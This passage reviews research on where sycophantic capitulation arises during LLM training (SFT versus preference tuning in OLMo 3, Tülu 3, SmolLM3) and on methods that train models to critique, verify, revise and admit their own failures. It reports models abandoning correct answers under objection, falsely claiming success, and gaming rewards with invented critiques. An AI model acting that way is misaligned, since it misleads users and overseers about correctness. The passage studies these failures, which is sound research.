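To find out which training data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data scored about equally in SmolLM3, SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. The models were also trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference tuning.

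This is weaker evidence than the benchmarks. The top dataset for OLMo 3 consists of maths problems about invented people, such as a farmer who weighs his cows to check a news report. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly reflect cheerful writing about people. Counting examples also doesn't capture the difference between preferred and rejected answers, which is what preference tuning trains the model on. The preferred answers scored higher in all three models.

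Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the SFT data came from commercial chat models, so some of its effect may be due to those models' own preference tuning.

### Preference pairs that teach a model to give in

Blank, Ying and colleagues found a large effect of preference tuning in OLMo 3 7B, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then objected in 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." None of the objections named another answer. The model abandoned 12.5% of its correct answers after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RL with checkable rewards.

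Blank and colleagues then retrained the SFT checkpoint on different versions of the preference data to find which pairs caused the increase. OLMo 3's developers had made almost half of the pairs by taking the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models.

| Training after the SFT checkpoint | Right answers abandoned |
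| --- | --- |
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on the full official data | 31.6% |
| DPO on the Qwen3 32B and 0.6B pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on those pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |
| DPO on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 only | 21.1% |
| More SFT, on the preferred answers only | 21.3% |

Swapping the labels made it almost impossible to get the model to change its answers. It also lowered the model's accuracy on the full test from 56% to 39%, partly because many of its answers no longer contained a readable choice.

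Hardly any of the preference data shows a user objecting to an answer. Only 4% of the pairs come from multi-turn conversations, and a search found 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. The labels also didn't favour agreement in general. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues argue that the model learned the difference between the two models that wrote the answers. If model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

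r(y) = log p_C(y) − log p_R(y)

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that C and R give to answer y. This reward is high for anything C is more likely to write than R, whether or not it makes the answer better. Qwen3 32B gave in to 13.6% of objections and Qwen3 0.6B to 0.6%, so training a model to be more like the first and less like the second could teach it to give in without a single example.

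To test this, they trained models on answers from 15 pairs of models, in which model C wrote the preferred answers and model R wrote the rejected ones. The log ratio ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which C and R gave in, explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Size alone doesn't explain the effect, since OLMo 2 7B gives in more often than OLMo 2 32B, and the trained model gave in more often when the 7B model wrote the preferred answers (17.9%) than when the 32B model did (11.9%). Something besides the ratio must also contribute, because training on answers from two small Llama models that gave in at nearly equal rates produced a model that gave in 21.9% of the time.

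Tülu 3 shows most clearly that the data matters more than the stage. Its official DPO stage reduced abandoned answers from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues used the same SFT checkpoint and prompts but had the two Qwen3 models write the answers, the rate rose to 27.0%.

In OLMo 3, capitulation grew at the preference stage. Models wrote the answers, and either a fixed rule or GPT-4.1 decided which to prefer. Human raters therefore did not cause this growth by choosing agreeable answers, which was the mechanism that started the inquiry.

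### Two results for OLMo 3 7B

Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised OLMo 3's rate of giving in by 3.3 percentage points. Blank and colleagues, whose test differed in several ways, found an increase of 19.1 points.

| | Yang and colleagues | Blank and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 500 maths and 500 medical, with free answers | 1,000 multiple-choice, with a letter as the answer |
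| Answers counted | Those the checkpoint got right | Questions that all 49 tested models got right |
| What the user says | Names a wrong answer, sometimes with invented evidence | Objects without naming an answer |
| Abandoned after SFT | 60.5% | 12.5% |
| Abandoned after DPO | 63.8% | 31.6% |
| Abandoned in the final model | 67.9% | 33.0% |

What the user says probably matters most. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a wrong answer, and OLMo 3 gave in to 97.5% of them after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so preference tuning had little room to raise the rate. The effect of DPO therefore almost disappears in their study too when it is measured the way Yang and colleagues measured it. Whether the user names an alternative also helped explain why Yao and colleagues disagreed with Huang and Cai about base models.

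Half of the SycEval rebuttals come before the question, in a new conversation that doesn't include the model's earlier answer. These rebuttals test whether the model defers to a claim, not whether it keeps its earlier answer. The score also combines maths, where OLMo 3 gave in more often after DPO (up from 47% to 54%), with medicine, where it gave in less often (down from 87% to 82%).

The conclusions also depend on the baseline. Yang and colleagues started from the base model and asked how much of the final behaviour was present by the end of SFT. Blank and colleagues started from the SFT checkpoint, without testing the base model, and asked what DPO added. OLMo 3 could have learned to accept a named answer before preference tuning and to back down from a bare objection during it.

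Both groups found that Tülu 3 gave in less after DPO. Yang and colleagues also tested rebuttals that corrected Tülu 3's wrong answers. It accepted 70% of these after SFT and 79% after DPO, so it became better at telling good objections from bad ones. OLMo 3 became slightly worse at this, accepting fewer correct rebuttals (71%, down from 76%) and more incorrect ones.

### An older version of the dispute

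The disagreement about stages goes back to 2022, when researchers at Anthropic had language models write the opinion questions that Yang and colleagues later used. The researchers found that larger models agreed with users more often and that the amount of RLHF made little difference, since even models with no RLHF agreed strongly. The researchers suggested that pretraining was responsible, because people who talk to each other online often share views.

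A later re-test on OpenAI's models produced a different result. On questions about language research, the largest of the original GPT-3 base models gave the user's side an average probability of 49% to 57%, depending on the run and the wording, and larger base models did not side with the user more than smaller ones. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, averaged 93%.

The re-test didn't point to RLHF as the only cause, though. Text-davinci-001 averaged 60% and text-davinci-002 averaged 95%, even though OpenAI had trained both with the same fine-tuning method and no reinforcement learning. As with Tülu 3, models given the same kind of training had very different results.

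Nobody fully explained the gap between the two companies' base models. The results stayed much the same when researchers changed the end of the prompt, or when they counted how often the model favoured the user's side instead of averaging the probabilities. One possible explanation was that Anthropic's model without RLHF had already had some assistant training, but a member of the team said it had not. Yang and colleagues found that all three base models they tested sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time, which is closer to Anthropic's finding. Newer base models may have learned some of this tendency from chat data in their pretraining.

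### Agreement and self-approval

No single stage is responsible for agreement with users in every model. Base training and SFT produced most of this agreement in the three open models. Preference tuning made OLMo 3 much more likely to back down when a user objected without giving a reason, but it made Tülu 3 less likely to do so.

These results can't be generalized to how leniently a model judges its own answers, because a model that backs down when a user objects might still approve its wrong answers when nobody objects. Xie and colleagues asked a model neutrally about its own answers, but they started from a finished chat model, so their experiment can't show which training stage made it lenient about trivia.

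The checkpoints needed for a direct test are public. A researcher could place the same right and wrong answers in the assistant turn of the SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, ask each model whether the answers are correct, and calculate sensitivity and criterion at each stage. Tülu 3 would be especially useful because its DPO stage increased capitulation with the Qwen3 pairs, but reduced it without them. If those pairs also changed how often the model approved its own wrong answers, that would link capitulation to self-approval.

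## Can training make a model more critical of its own work?

Training can make a model a better critic, and preference tuning is one method that has done so. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on people's preferences between critiques, and it wrote more thorough and more accurate critiques of code than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. But CriticGPT reviewed answers that researchers gave it rather than its own. The methods that have improved how models treat their own answers mostly reward correct verdicts or successful revisions, and some make the model object less.

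### Rewarding the critiques that people prefer

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes how OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this. They then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description of the bug. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

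Contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on errors ChatGPT had made itself. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

The planted bugs gave raters something definite to look for. Critics that OpenAI trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because raters agreed less often about which critique was better. Raters also miss flaws when they judge ordinary answers. CriticGPT found problems in some ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Contractors who reviewed those answers with its critiques substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, while a second rater working without critiques gave similarly low ratings in 6%.

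Critics that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. To control this trade-off, OpenAI generated 28 critiques of each answer, added a bonus to each critique's reward-model score for every passage it criticised, and chose the critique with the highest total. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques with fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT did alone.

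Complaining more often can't explain all of CriticGPT's improvement. On errors that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's output, CriticGPT without the search was more comprehensive and made fewer false claims than the ChatGPT version with similar training, so it had become better at detecting errors. Compared with the production version of ChatGPT, which had much more training, it made fewer false claims but missed more errors.

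CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, so CriticGPT was reviewing the work of a closely related model. But the code was in CriticGPT's prompt, not in its own turn. In the tests of finished code described earlier, models were most lenient towards work they had just written in the same conversation.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, tested critique training when the judge has no planted bug to refer to. They trained five critic models in two ways. In the first, another language model chose the better of two critiques, and the critic learned from these choices through DPO. In the second, the model that had written the answer revised it five times using each critique, and the critic's reward was the share of revisions that the judge preferred to the original answer.

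On new questions, GPT-4 preferred the revised answer to the original 71% of the time when the critics were untrained, 73% when they were trained on preferred critiques, and 81% when they were trained on the results of revision. Human evaluators found the preference-trained critic's critiques thorough, but its suggestions were often vague and it sometimes described errors that weren't there. Preferences can therefore reward a model for seeming rigorous, much as they can for seeming confident.

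### Avoiding a fault on request

An older result from Anthropic seems to show that preference tuning improves self-correction. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested models at intervals between 50 and 1,000 steps of RLHF. One test asks questions that invite a stereotype. In one example, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A bias score of 0 means no stereotyping, and 1 means that every definite answer follows the stereotype.

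After 800 steps of RLHF, the largest model (175 billion parameters) scored about 0.20. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered the score by about 43%, and an instruction followed by written reasoning lowered it by about 84%. The score also fell as RLHF continued, with or without the instruction, but most steeply with the instruction alone.

In the second test, the model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student, and the researchers changed only the student's race. When told to ignore race, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white ones after 50 steps of RLHF. The gap closed at about 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps the model was 10 points more likely to admit Black students. In a third test, on choosing pronouns for people in various occupations, more RLHF had no clear effect.

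In all three tests, the instruction names the fault and comes before the final answer, so the model never has to criticise an answer it has already given. It can comply by following a general policy, such as choosing "can't be determined" whenever a question mentions a stereotyped group. In the pronoun test, the largest model mostly switched to neutral pronouns. To criticise its own finished answer, a model has to work out what is wrong with it and contradict what it said earlier, usually without a hint about the kind of error.

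The admissions result shows how one ability can improve without the other. More RLHF made the model respond more strongly to the instruction, but past 600 steps the stronger response moved it further from equal treatment. The curves from Ganguli and colleagues include no checkpoint without RLHF, so they show the effect of additional preference tuning, not the difference from a base model.

Later papers disagree about how general the ability is. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) challenges the finding that it appears only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not morally sensitive and can't use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves.

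### Teaching a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its own answers, using a method they call SCoRe. The model answered 500 maths problems, read a message suggesting there might be an error, and tried again. Their "base model" is Gemini before this extra training, so these results don't compare a pretrained model with a tuned one.

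| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
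| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training the model to imitate corrections failed in two ways. In one, the model learned to leave its answers almost unchanged, as in the fourth row. In the other, it learned to fix the original model's mistakes, which were in its training examples, but got worse at fixing the mistakes it made after training.

Reinforcement learning on the model's current answers avoids the second problem but not the first. A model gets the same reward whether it repeats a correct first answer or corrects a wrong one, and on the training problems it is easier to learn to answer correctly at first and repeat the answer. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward correct second answers, the model soon stopped changing its answers.

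SCoRe prevents this in two stages. In the first, the reward depends only on the second answer, while a strong KL penalty (the kind used in RLHF) keeps first answers close to the original model's. The model goes on making its usual mistakes, so it can improve its reward only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. The table shows the total reward with α set to 2 for illustration.

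| First answer | Second answer | Total without the bonus | Total with the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, fixing a wrong answer earns 4 points more than spoiling a right one, whereas without it both earn the same total. But a model that deliberately got the first answer wrong and then corrected it would also earn more than one that was right both times. There is no sign that Gemini learned to do this, since its first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points between attempts with the full method, 2.6 without the bonus, and 2.2 without the first stage.

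On maths, training with SCoRe made Gemini less critical of its own work. Before training, revising its answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points; afterwards, revising raised it by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. In programming, where Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the improvement came from fixing more errors.

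The programming results also show that a model that can correct other models' work may not be able to correct its own. After SFT on paired answers, the model repaired 59.8% of faulty programs by an older Google model, almost as many as the 60.6% it repaired after SCoRe training. When the two versions revised their own programs, the SFT version lost 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, while the SCoRe version gained 12.2. A critic trained on other people's or models' answers, as CriticGPT was, could have the same limitation.

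### Comparing the rewards on one model

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT, DPO, ordinary reinforcement learning and a reward based on how the model's answer changed. Qwen3.5 9B answered science questions, received a comment on each answer, and answered again. The new reward was 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer. Training with this reward used critical, neutral and approving comments so that the model couldn't learn to change its answer whenever it was criticised. The reported results are averages over tests in chemistry, biology and earth science.

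| Training | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the released model | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| SFT | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| DPO | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on the final answer | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Reward for the change between answers | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| The same, plus a second model that picks the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% |

The paper's headline results, in the last row, benefit from an extra model that reads both answers and chooses between them, so the row above is a better test of the reward. In that row, only the reward for the change between answers produced a large net gain. DPO had little effect in either direction, although other preference pairs might have given a different result, as they did for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

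A small penalty for leaving a wrong answer uncorrected helped make the model more self-critical. When the researchers raised the penalty from 0.1 to 0.4, the model changed more of its answers, but it corrected fewer errors and abandoned more right answers.

Converting these results into shares of the answers that were initially wrong or right makes them easier to compare with SCoRe's. The ReCrit figures leave out the second model.

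| Training and task | Wrong answers fixed, before | Wrong answers fixed, after | Right answers spoiled, before | Right answers spoiled, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCoRe, maths | 10% | 15% | 30% | 2% |
| SCoRe, programming | 17% | 32% | 9% | 6% |
| ReCrit, science questions | 5% | 15% | 6% | 4% |

In all three cases the model fixed more wrong answers and spoiled fewer right ones, so its revisions became more selective. If it had only become more critical or more lenient overall, both rates should have moved in the same direction. The change could reflect better detection of errors, but a model that is better at solving problems will also fix more answers and spoil fewer when it tries again. Better problem-solving could explain part of SCoRe's result on maths, where first answers also improved. It is a weaker explanation for ReCrit, whose first answers improved by only about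 a point.

### Rewarding the verdict itself

A critic rewarded only for the revisions its criticism leads to may never learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Critique-RL* with two models built from the same starting model, training only the critic. The other model answers a question, the critic criticises the answer, and the other model then revises it.

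The researchers tried several rewards based on the revised answer. One gave 1 point whenever the revision was right, which made critics too conservative. Another gave 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, which made them too aggressive.

Suppose the critic can't tell which answers are wrong, and 70% are right. If it approves an answer, the answer stays the same. If it objects, the other model corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 30% of right ones wrong.

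| Reward | Average if the critic always approves | Average if the critic always objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for any right revision | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 1 for a correction, 0.2 for keeping a right answer | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Both rewards favour critics that haven't learned to detect errors. The first favours one that approves everything, and the second favours one that objects to everything, even though its objections lower accuracy from 70% to 58%.

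Critique-RL therefore has a first stage that rewards the critic only for correct verdicts on the original answer. The second stage rewards correct revisions. To preserve the critic's ability to judge, it also includes a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for moving away from the first-stage critic. The results below are for Qwen2.5 3B on the MATH dataset.

| Critic | Correct verdicts | Right answers after revision |
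| --- | --- | --- |
| After SFT | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| After the first stage | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| After the second stage | 82.8% | 48.6% |

Only 36.9% of the original answers were right, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have given 63.1% correct verdicts. The SFT critic did barely better. During training on school maths problems, the first stage improved verdicts on both right and wrong answers. A change in leniency can't do that, so the critic must have got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But as with CriticGPT, it was judging another model's answers.

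Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models to judge their own answers, using batches in which half the answers were right and half were wrong. Without this balance, a model that gets 90% of problems right could earn 90% of the reward by approving every answer. Reinforcement learning on unbalanced batches could therefore make a strong model lenient, even without any human preference for confidence.

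The researchers compared this with training the same models to answer maths problems. The table shows how often each version correctly judged a different model's solutions.

| Model | Before training | Trained to answer | Trained to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 46% | 46% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 60% | 55% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 64% | 69% | 70% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to answer doesn't teach a model to check answers. Their results for the two smaller models support this, but training the largest model to answer improved its judging almost as much as training it to judge did. Training the models to judge also made them about as good at answering as training them to answer did, and their solutions were much shorter, with the 7B model using about a quarter as many tokens.

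In Chen and colleagues' training, the model reads its old answer in a new prompt. *DeepSeekMath-V2* deals with the harder case, where a model writes an answer and assesses it in the same response. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noticed that their proof-writing model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward to

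R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof (0, 0.5 or 1), s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m measures whether the faults it describes are real and justify that score. Suppose m is 1.

| Proof | Model's verdict | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | Sound | 1.00 |
| Sound | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Sound | 0 |

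A model that admits its proof failed earns some reward, but never as much as for a good proof. The factor m prevents the problem CriticGPT had with invented bugs. When Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier on scores alone, it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. Adding a second model to check those reasons raised the quality of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making them harsher, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

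After this training, the proof-writing model could pick out its better proofs. The proofs it rated best out of 32 attempts scored well above the average attempt. On competition problems it couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs. It can still learn the verifier's mistakes, because training also rewards it for approving a flawed proof that the verifier accepts.

### Training a model to admit failure

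A model can detect an error and still not mention it, so some researchers train models to report their failures. The reward for the report has to be separate from the reward for the answer, because training would discourage admissions if they lowered the answer's score. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess, with an explicit reward for the report. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that such rewards can be effective.

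Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B without such a reward, on a puzzle in which the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer. They first used SFT to teach the model to say when its attempt had failed. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions, and repeated this second step 20 times with different random seeds.

The 20 models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they correctly reported ranged from 26% to 90%. On average, they reported 63% of their failures, compared with 68% before reinforcement learning, though half of the models reported a larger share than the starting model did. They falsely reported success in 9% to 28% of failed attempts, and in 2% to 59% in the 7-billion-parameter version.

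Very small differences were enough to cause this. In one test, the researchers kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding. Admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. The models that stayed silent may still have had evidence of failure. A message saying the answer was wrong did little to make reports more consistent. Inserting the blank line that normally came before a report made admissions more frequent and more consistent.

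The reward can also indirectly make admissions of failure less common. A model admits failure only in failed attempts, and reinforcement learning lowers the probability of everything in a failed attempt, including the admission. In a small pilot, exempting the admission from this effect raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average. Larger follow-ups did not show that the exemption reliably reduced differences between runs.

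Penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on failed attempts worked better. It halved the spread of admission rates in the small model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it cut false claims of success from 27% of failures to 14%, and failures without any comment from 21% to 2%. The penalty preserves the model's existing habit of admitting failure. Rewarding admissions directly can strengthen that habit too, but only while the model still sometimes admits failure, because reinforcement learning can't reward behaviour that never appears in the model's samples.

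The models were small and the task was artificial, and the researchers did not find such a large spread in smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models. But the result is a reason to be cautious about any comparison of one base model with one tuned version. If nothing in the training rewards self-criticism, a second run of the same recipe could produce a model that is much more or much less likely to admit its errors.
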